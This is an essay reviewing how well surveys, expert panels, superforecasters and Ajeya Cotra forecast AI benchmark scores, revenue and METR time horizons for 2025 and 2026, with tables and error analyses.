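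The rankings also suggest that a few weeks of extra information helped. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 of the 413 ranked forecasters answered before o3 and 275 after it. It also gives three staff members' ranks, both overall and within these groups. Those ranks imply that only two of the top 16 forecasters, and eight of the top 41, answered before o3. If the date had made no difference, about five of the top 16 and 14 of the top 41 would have done so.

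Epoch AI's reviewer had made a mistake similar to the later group's. In May 2025 he expected the FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and he considered even 75% reasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so a system that mastered the first two levels would score 75%. Looking back, he thought these levels didn't separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. He also thought he had changed his forecast too much after o3.

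The second point is fairly specific, because the before-and-after medians show the size of the effect, but it would be hard to turn into a rule. This is because forecasters who raised their MATH forecasts after Minerva in 2022 were right to do so, and many should have raised them further.

### Wrong starting scores

Some of the errors may have come from the information the organisers supplied. They told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government testing institute had already measured 45% for o1, an earlier OpenAI model.

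The score supplied for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The organisers added o3's 71.7% to the survey after its release, but Binksmith and colleagues later explained that it didn't count because o3 had taken the best of five attempts at each problem, and the rules allowed only one. The best permitted score at the end of December was about 62%.

Suppose the respondents had expected the same gains but had started from the correct scores.

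| Benchmark | Score supplied | Correct starting score | Median forecast | Forecast with the same gain from the correct score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 72% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 62% | 88% | 78.3% | 80.9% |

The correction halves the forecast error on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, it turns a seven-point overprediction into an underprediction of less than three points. A participant in the 2021 contest had blamed the contest's low forecasts on the same kind of anchoring.

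This calculation assumes that people add a gain to the score they are shown. Many didn't reason that way about SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that scores usually rise quickly to a benchmark's ceiling, and they would have predicted nearly 90% from either starting point. Others, who answered before the organisers updated the figure, started from 55%. The wrong scores therefore plausibly caused part of each miss, and 10 points is a reasonable upper estimate for Cybench.

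An outdated starting figure also contributed to the survey's largest error outside the benchmarks, which was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. But Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

### Epoch AI's explanations

Epoch AI's reviewer read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts and guessed that two mistakes explained most of the error. Some respondents said only that the tasks looked hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because evidence of hacking ability would bring more scrutiny.

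The second explanation is more useful because it identifies a wrong belief about what companies would choose to test and publish, and a benchmark forecast is partly a forecast of that choice. Forecasters can check such a belief by looking at how often companies have reported results on similar tests. The reviewer didn't estimate how many points of error either mistake caused, and he didn't discuss the missing o1 score in his review.

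His advice to extrapolate is less definite than it sounds, because the same data can support very different extrapolations. On OSWorld, for example, the best score rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the end of the year. A straight line through those points gives 43% a year later. But the score had also doubled in eight months, and another year at that rate gives

24.5 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 69%.

The outcome was 72.6%. A forecaster told to follow the trend could have been wrong by 30 points or by three. Epoch AI found the same problem in the RE-Bench forecasts, where respondents who cited past rates of improvement made different forecasts. A few of them forecast scores above the theoretical maximum, apparently without considering that the scores had a limit.

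Some forecasters wrote that they expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because its coding tasks suited models like o3. Others said many companies were working specifically to raise their scores on it, since Anthropic often put this benchmark first when announcing a model. A third group expected scores to rise rapidly towards a ceiling, as benchmark scores usually do.

The reviewer thought these arguments were broadly correct, so he found it "slightly puzzling" that the score stopped near 81%. Faulty questions probably didn't explain it, because separate analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. He suggested models might still be unable to solve some of the problems, or the result might be due to chance. He advised forecasters as a whole not to change much in response.

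He also reported that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had run. To reach the median forecast of 88%, a single model would have needed to solve more problems than all of those models combined.

*AI 2027* made the same mistake. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The three AI Futures Project staff members in the survey also did worst on questions where their forecasts were too high, one on SWE-bench Verified and two on RE-Bench. They did particularly well on Cybench, where most people's forecasts were too low. One would expect this pattern from people who forecast fast progress on every benchmark.

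### How wide the respondents' intervals were

Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each forecast.

| Question | Intervals given | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Combined revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public attention to AI | 111 | 73.0% |

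About 81% of the intervals for the five benchmarks contained the outcome, or 77% if the other two questions are included. This appears far better than in 2021, when two of the crowd's four 90% intervals missed within a year.

However, the 684 benchmark intervals refer to only five outcomes, and the same few models produced most of those. If Cybench had ended at 95%, a smaller share of the intervals would have contained the outcome, even though the forecasters would have been no worse at judging their own uncertainty. Fewer than half of the respondents gave intervals, and those who did may have been more practised. The results are consistent with good calibration on benchmarks in 2025 and give some evidence of overconfidence about revenue.

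### The 2026 survey and late-2026 results

The organisers ran another survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It again covered benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and added a question about how much AI speeds up people's work. Two of its questions have matching markets on Manifold, a site where people trade predictions with play money. The market prices give some idea of what informed people expected, but they are not a substitute for forecasts made in January because they can move whenever news arrives.

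METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a given success rate. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders put about half the probability on a doubling time below 3.9 months. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the question resolves near that figure, the result will be close to the market's median forecast.

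The other is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The prices in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* imply a median of about 172, with a 14% chance of 180 or more. Because the index isn't capped at 100%, it is more useful for comparing forecasts from one year to the next.

In December 2024, most forecasters expected the best FrontierMath score to stay below 24% for a year, but less than two years later the benchmark was nearly useless for forecasting. The 2025 outcome of 40.7% was for the first three tiers. During 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* came to give a 99% chance that the best score on those tiers would reach at least 80% by the end of the year. In September, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6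 Astra had scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier.

### Biology experts and superforecasters

Respondents to the AI Digest survey already followed AI closely. Studies of superforecasters and of specialists in other fields from the same period had much less encouraging results.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters predicted when AI would reach certain abilities, such as matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test asks how to fix problems in complicated laboratory procedures. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

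Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top team until after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio, one of the organisations behind the test, and found that o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Those participants' forecasts were at least five years too late.

This mistake affected the study's main subject, the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the yearly risk of one with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. The experts thought that was years away, but o3 had already done it.

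The institute described the error as underestimating AI's current abilities. If that is right, the remedy is to test the latest models before asking for forecasts, and better extrapolation methods would help little. Respondents to the AI Digest survey made a related mistake when they gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high by the end of 2025. Many didn't expect AI to give non-experts meaningful help. Epoch AI counts the question as a yes, although the organisers had said in May that it would be ambiguous because OpenAI had changed its rating system.

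#### A test in the laboratory

Forecasters did, however, overestimate what people would achieve with AI's help. In mid-2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three basic tasks involved in making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with forecasts from 77 people.

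| Group | Forecast success rate, internet only | Forecast success rate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These percentages correspond to about five people in the first group and four in the second. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but they rule out most of the forecasts. If AI had given novices a 16% chance of success, as the superforecasters expected, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed only about 0.4% of the time.

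Together, the two biology studies resemble Prieto's findings from the earlier Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated some other measures. To predict whether AI can answer difficult questions about laboratory work, a virologist needs to be familiar with the models. Predicting whether a beginner will then succeed in the lab also requires knowledge of beginners, and the virologists in this study greatly overestimated how well beginners would do even without AI.

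After learning the result, forecasters predicted a success rate of 7% for novices with AI if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They revised their forecasts by moving close to the latest figure and adding a little, as many participants in the 2022 tournament had done when forecasting the cost of training AI. A later trial could show whether they overcorrected.

### The expert panel on AI

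The Forecasting Research Institute also collects regular forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes more than 330 computer scientists, industry specialists, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The same people answer new questions in each round, which makes the panel more useful for studying change than a survey anyone can join. Several of its forecasts for 2026 and later have already proved too low.

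#### Difficult programming problems

In November and December 2025, LEAP asked participants to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for the end of 2030. The question will resolve at 33% or higher even if later problem sets are harder.

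A reader pointed out that the test contained only 15 problems. When the panel made its forecasts, each of the top four models had solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven points, and the standard error of a score of five out of 15 is

√(0.333 × 0.667 / 15) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 points. The jump from one problem to five therefore exaggerates how suddenly models improved. It remains a clear miss under the rules, since the question asks for the best score any model achieves, and a forecaster should expect the highest of many noisy scores to be high.

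#### Longer tasks

In spring 2026, LEAP members forecast what METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. In 18 days, the horizon had risen by 84% of the increase that the experts expected by the end of December.

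The experts' forecast implied that the 80% horizon would double about every seven months, roughly half as fast as the rate METR reported in November for tasks that models complete half the time. If the 80% horizon grew at the rate METR reported after 8 May, it would have passed eight hours in October and would reach about 14 hours by the end of 2026, four times the panel's forecasts. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. These figures for growth after 8 May are extrapolations, and METR has moved to harder tasks, so the official result could be quite different.

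The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did here, although they had been the more cautious group on AI in the 2022 tournament. They also changed their views more over the panel's first nine months. LEAP asks members to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters had recognised that AI was moving faster than they had thought, but their forecast of the next few months still wasn't good.

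#### A famous mathematical problem

LEAP also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize for each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the problems by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

On 20 November 2026, 14 months after the forecast, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The timing is surprising, though the 60% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happened. If the experts had assumed a constant yearly chance of a solution, their 60% would imply a probability of about 7% by that date.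 Experts who expected AI to keep improving would have put more of the probability in later years, and so less than 7% in the first 14 months.

#### A wider comparison

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd said he had underestimated progress too, although he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030.

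The LEAP results support most of this ranking, but the superforecasters were slightly closer than the experts on METR's time horizon. The white paper on the panel also reports wide disagreement among experts, which accounts for about half of the variation in their answers. A group's median can be far too low even when many of its members are close. On LiveCodeBench Pro, for example, a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

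### Whether forecasting improved

The AI Digest respondents did much better in 2025 than Hypermind's crowd did in 2021, but several differences between the two could explain this even if no one had learned from earlier mistakes.

The forecasters were different people. AI Digest's respondents volunteered because they followed AI, and most expected it to become extremely powerful within 15 years. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will do well in a year of rapid progress. Few of these respondents are likely to have made forecasts in 2021, which we would need to judge whether they had improved.

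Optimism wasn't the whole explanation, because respondents who expected human-level AI later were about as accurate on the benchmarks. Those who expected it by 2030 had an average score of −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, most of the second group still expected it by 2040, so the comparison doesn't show how real sceptics would have done. The AI Futures Project suggested that because the respondents were about right on benchmarks, AI might be on track to reach human level by their median date of 2030, though it called this inference naive. The similar accuracy of people with later dates weakens that inference.

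Forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting four years ahead, so it is unfair to compare the 2025 survey with the 2021 crowd's forecasts for June 2025. A fairer comparison is with the 2021 crowd's first deadline, which was only nine months away. The crowd did badly on that one too, so a one-year horizon can't explain why the 2025 survey's forecasters did better.

Ceilings also explain only part of the difference. SWE-bench Verified started closest to its ceiling, but respondents' forecasts for it were too high. FrontierMath, OSWorld and Cybench all started at 35% or lower, which left plenty of room for large misses.

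The o3 announcement casts more serious doubt on any claim that forecasters learned. Respondents who forecast FrontierMath scores before the announcement predicted only about a quarter of the gain, even though they were optimists forecasting a year ahead. As with Minerva in 2022, later forecasters could do better simply because a large jump had already happened.

LEAP's experts made forecasts in the same period, and a year later they were still greatly underestimating progress on difficult programming problems. They probably wouldn't have done so if the field as a whole had learned to expect faster progress. The benchmarks were different, so this doesn't prove that AI Digest's respondents were better forecasters, but it does suggest that accuracy depends more on whom organisers ask than on any general improvement since 2021.

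#### A comparison that could isolate learning

To separate learning from other causes of improvement, organisers would need to follow the same forecasters over several years and ask them about benchmarks with similar starting scores and deadlines. Before the next round, they could give a random half of the forecasters a review of their earlier misses and the other half only the current scores. Everyone would have to answer within a few days, so that a new model's release couldn't inform only some of the forecasts. If the first half then forecast better, the review would be the likely reason.

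They would also need to allow for years when progress was easy to predict. One way is to compare each forecast with a mechanical rule that the organisers fix in advance, such as continuing the past year's trend. When progress is regular, both the rule and the forecasters do well, so only a growing lead over the rule would suggest better judgement. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament had no lead over such a rule.

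LEAP could run this experiment, since 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered both the first and the eighth rounds. A clear answer would take several years, because benchmark results from the same year are closely related. Until then, the closest evidence comes from individuals who forecast in successive years and explained their errors in between.

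## Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Cotra, who criticised other people's low spending forecasts in 2023, published her own forecasts for 2025 and 2026 and reviewed them as results came in. Her record provides limited evidence on whether someone who explains one year's errors does better the next.

### The forecasts for 2025

Cotra entered the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She finished third, and she seems to be one of only two forecasters in the top 16 who answered before the announcement.

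In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she reviewed her answers. Her forecasts were somewhat too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 raised the record just after she answered. Her forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings were reasonably accurate, and she somewhat overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

Her worst miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (their December revenue multiplied by 12). She predicted $17 billion and the outcome was $30.5 billion. This barely hurt her ranking, because the median respondent had predicted $16 billion.

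Cotra noted that her errors reversed the usual pattern, in which people underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how well it will do in practice. Prieto had found roughly the usual pattern in the earlier Metaculus tournament. Cotra felt she had made the usual mistake in previous years, but she hadn't recorded clear forecasts that could confirm it.

She considered two explanations for the revenue miss. The first was that she had misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, which was very close to $17 billion. That reading would have made her worst forecast one of her best. She rejected this explanation because she realised she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, and that figure was already annualised.

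The second explanation was that the starting figure was too low. The survey gave about $4.5 billion by her account, while a friend who looked into it put the true figure at about $6.4 billion. Her forecast implied growth of 17 / 4.5 ≈ 3.8 times, and the same growth from the higher figure gives

6.4 × 3.8 ≈ $24 billion.

The wrong starting figure therefore explains about half of the miss. The other half came from revenue growing almost fivefold, when she had heard that it usually tripled or quadrupled each year.

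Cotra did not explain her benchmark errors. She might have overestimated the models or forgotten that scores often stall before 100%, and each mistake would need a different correction.

### The forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year, including these.

| Quantity | Value when she forecast | Median for end of 2026 | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
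| METR's 50% time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | Not given |
| FrontierMath, first three tiers | 40.7% | About 80% | Not given |
| Combined annualised revenue | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | +4 points | −10 to +8 points |

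#### The time horizon

METR gives AI agents well over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of these tasks, it has also paid skilled people to do them, and it uses the average time of those who succeeded as the task's length. METR then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to task length, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

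A simple curve of this kind is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. An agent with a five-hour horizon would then succeed at 83% of one-hour tasks and 20% of twenty-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only an hour and a quarter. METR's curves can be steeper or shallower than this one, but the 80% horizon is always the shorter of the two.

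An agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, so an agent with a five-hour horizon can't necessarily do every five-hour job.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in January, at almost five hours. Cotra remembered that horizons had doubled about twice a year since 2019, which gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up recently.

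#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In January the Epoch Capabilities Index covered 37 benchmarks, and each index score corresponded to an expected score on each benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top score, 154, and the record had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra's forecast of 169 is about what another year at that rate would produce.

An index value of 169 corresponded to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. Cotra lowered this to about 80% because progress would probably slow near the maximum score. For the harder fourth tier, she used the score the index implied.

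#### Revenue and public opinion

Cotra described her revenue forecast of $110 billion as a fivefold rise, which was her best guess for the true growth in 2025. But $110 billion is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and a fivefold rise would give about $150 billion. She mostly expected little change in public opinion, though her ranges were wide.

#### Whether the 2025 errors lowered these forecasts

There is little sign that Cotra lowered her next forecasts in response to having overestimated most benchmarks. She did not discount her forecast for the index, and she set her time horizon forecast above her own extrapolation. Her only cut was the five points on FrontierMath, for which she gave a general reason about ceilings. In August she recalled that several people whose views she respected had told her at the time that her forecasts were probably too bullish.

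### The retrospective after seven weeks

Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* on 5 March 2026 that the time-horizon forecast was much too conservative. She changed her mind because of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 after correcting an error in its analysis.

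On METR's current set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes. A 24-hour horizon is 2.2 doublings longer than that, and Opus 4.6's was already 1.2 doublings longer with more than ten months of the year left.

The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra put more weight on how Opus 4.6 did on individual tasks. METR estimated that 19 of its tasks would take a person more than eight hours, though only five of those had a measured human time. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once in six attempts and four of them every time. She also cited AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

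#### The error she named

Cotra had assumed two doublings a year, the average over seven years, although more recent growth was faster. In the notes to the Planned Obsolescence post, she calculated what the growth rates from other periods would have implied, starting each time from five hours.

| Period used for the trend | Time to double | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 16 hours |
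| Her rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours |
| Since 2024 | About 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

She also found a smaller mistake, which was that she had counted growth from January even though Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November. Including the extra weeks raises the last figure in the table from 54 to about 68 hours.

Her revised guess was that agents would reach more than 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it. She didn't show a calculation, but 12 hours in early February, doubling every 3.5 months, comes to

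12 × 2^(10.8/3.5) ≈ 102 hours.

Cotra also expected fast growth because a project that would take one person several months can often be split into shorter tasks, whereas a one-hour task such as fixing a single bug is hard to split. If AI agents can hand work to one another at that scale, an agent that can manage 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on much longer projects. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could take two months.

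#### How the diagnosis does on the four tests

The diagnosis identifies a specific input, the period used for the trend. Because the table gives the size of the error, the diagnosis passes the second test better than most of the 2022 explanations did. It also implies a method anyone can copy, which is to extrapolate from the past year instead of the past seven.

Cotra's forecast of "over 100 hours" would be hard to prove wrong with later results, because it has no upper limit and she expected METR to struggle to measure horizons that long. She also chose the new rule just after seeing an unusually high result, which would make almost any rule based on recent data look better than one based on older data.

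Todd reached a similar diagnosis after reviewing different forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between it and the slower one, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

Time horizons may have exaggerated the speed-up. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. A slight improvement in a model can therefore raise its horizon sharply within that range. This may have inflated horizon growth in 2024. It matters less for 2025, because the best horizon had reached about an hour by March 2025, and beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take.

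### The results by late 2026

#### Time horizons on a new set of tasks

METR soon ran out of hard tasks, as Cotra had predicted. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months.

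A work week is roughly 40 hours, between the 24 hours Cotra forecast in January and the 100 hours she expected in March. The figure isn't precise enough to test either forecast, because Faisal doesn't say how often the models succeeded at such tasks. The models' 50% horizon could be shorter or longer than a work week.

Horizons would have to double about every 5.7 months to grow from 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026. Her March figure implies a doubling about every 3.5 months, almost exactly the doubling time METR reported, although METR's trend also includes models from before 2026.

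Results from the old and new sets of tasks may also not be comparable, because a model could do better or worse on the new tasks than on old ones that take people equally long. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was itself very uncertain.

This problem affects growth rates less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times affect the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, according to Faisal.

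If the old scale had continued and horizons had doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach about 61 hours at the end of 2026 starting from Opus 4.5's figure, or about 96 hours starting from Opus 4.6's. Both are well above the 80th percentile of the January forecast and somewhat below the March one. So Cotra was probably right to switch to the faster trend, though nobody can properly settle either forecast without running the newest models on enough long tasks of the old kind. She had noted in January that new tasks would change the measure, but decided not to think too hard about it.

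#### The other numerical forecasts

The best FrontierMath score reached 94% by September, according to Todd. With four months left, Cotra's 80% had foreseen

(80 − 40.7) / (94 − 40.7) ≈ 74%

of the gain. Her allowance for a slowdown near the ceiling made the forecast worse, since 85% would have been closer. On the fourth tier, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% the same month, almost certainly more than an index of 169 implied for problems harder than those in the first three tiers. Epoch AI had revised that tier since her forecast, so this comparison isn't clean either.

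Her index forecast may turn out better. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The Manifold prediction market implied a final figure of about 172, compared with her 169. She had based this forecast on the index's recent rate of growth, an approach she later recommended for time horizons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures, including the index, began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. Averaging growth over a longer period would therefore have given a lower forecast.

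Cotra's revenue forecast was probably too low again. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion by July. That total excludes xAI, and five months of the year remained. The fivefold growth she described would have been a better forecast than her number.

#### Ten tasks and one extreme milestone

Cotra had also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She scored them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) on 13 August, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

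| Area | Task at about 80% | Status in August | Task at about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
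| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a very good ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Arguably done |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. With 60% of the time gone, it had completed three easier tasks and one harder one, counting the doubtful cases in her favour. Four of the expected five is about a third faster than an even pace, and Cotra's own estimate was 30% to 50% faster. The count is small and depends on generous readings. For example, she accepted the mathematics paper only "in spirit", because critics doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write one.

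Cotra had given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She kept this figure in March, although other forecasters had told her it seemed a bit high. Based on observations from September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. If the milestone isn't reached, that would be consistent with her forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

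The milestone may still be nearer than most people expected. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Naam (2026) is more doubtful in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google when compared with company data on real work. This weakens any inference from Cotra's time-horizon forecast to automated research, but it doesn't count against the forecast itself, which was about METR's tasks.

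### Correcting for the last error

Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were slightly too high on most benchmarks, while her forecasts for 2026 were too low on FrontierMath and probably on time horizons. Her published reasons suggest that the 2026 forecasts were low because she relied on an old growth rate from memory without checking it, not because she overcorrected for 2025.

In a simple model, whether correcting for last year's error helps depends on the size of the forecaster's bias relative to chance. Suppose her forecasts are too low by b points on average, and chance adds an independent error each year with a standard deviation of σ. Without a correction, her average squared error is b² + σ². If she adds the whole of last year's error to her next forecast, she removes the bias but carries over last year's chance error, so her average squared error becomes 2σ². The full correction therefore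 helps only when b is larger than σ.

If a forecaster has a steady bias (b) of 5 points and a typical chance error (σ) of 10, correcting for all of last year's error raises the average squared error from 125 to 200. The best correction is a fraction b² / (b² + σ²) of last year's error, here one fifth, which lowers the average squared error only to 120. A forecaster with one year of results can't know b or σ, and forecast errors from the same year tend to be correlated.

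In March, Cotra replaced a faulty input, the time horizon. This avoids some of this problem, because the new input determines how much the forecast changes, rather than the size of the miss. In August, after finding that AI had done several tasks earlier than she expected, she said she shouldn't necessarily raise her probabilities for the extreme milestones "mechanically". She had picked the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

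Her new rule also has a weakness, because last year's growth rate is a good guide only while that rate holds. Her forecast for 2025 revenue was far too low because she assumed growth close to the usual rate, and growth sped up. Growth can also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the growth of horizons at about ten times a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November. If growth slows in 2027, forecasts extrapolated from 2026 will be too high.
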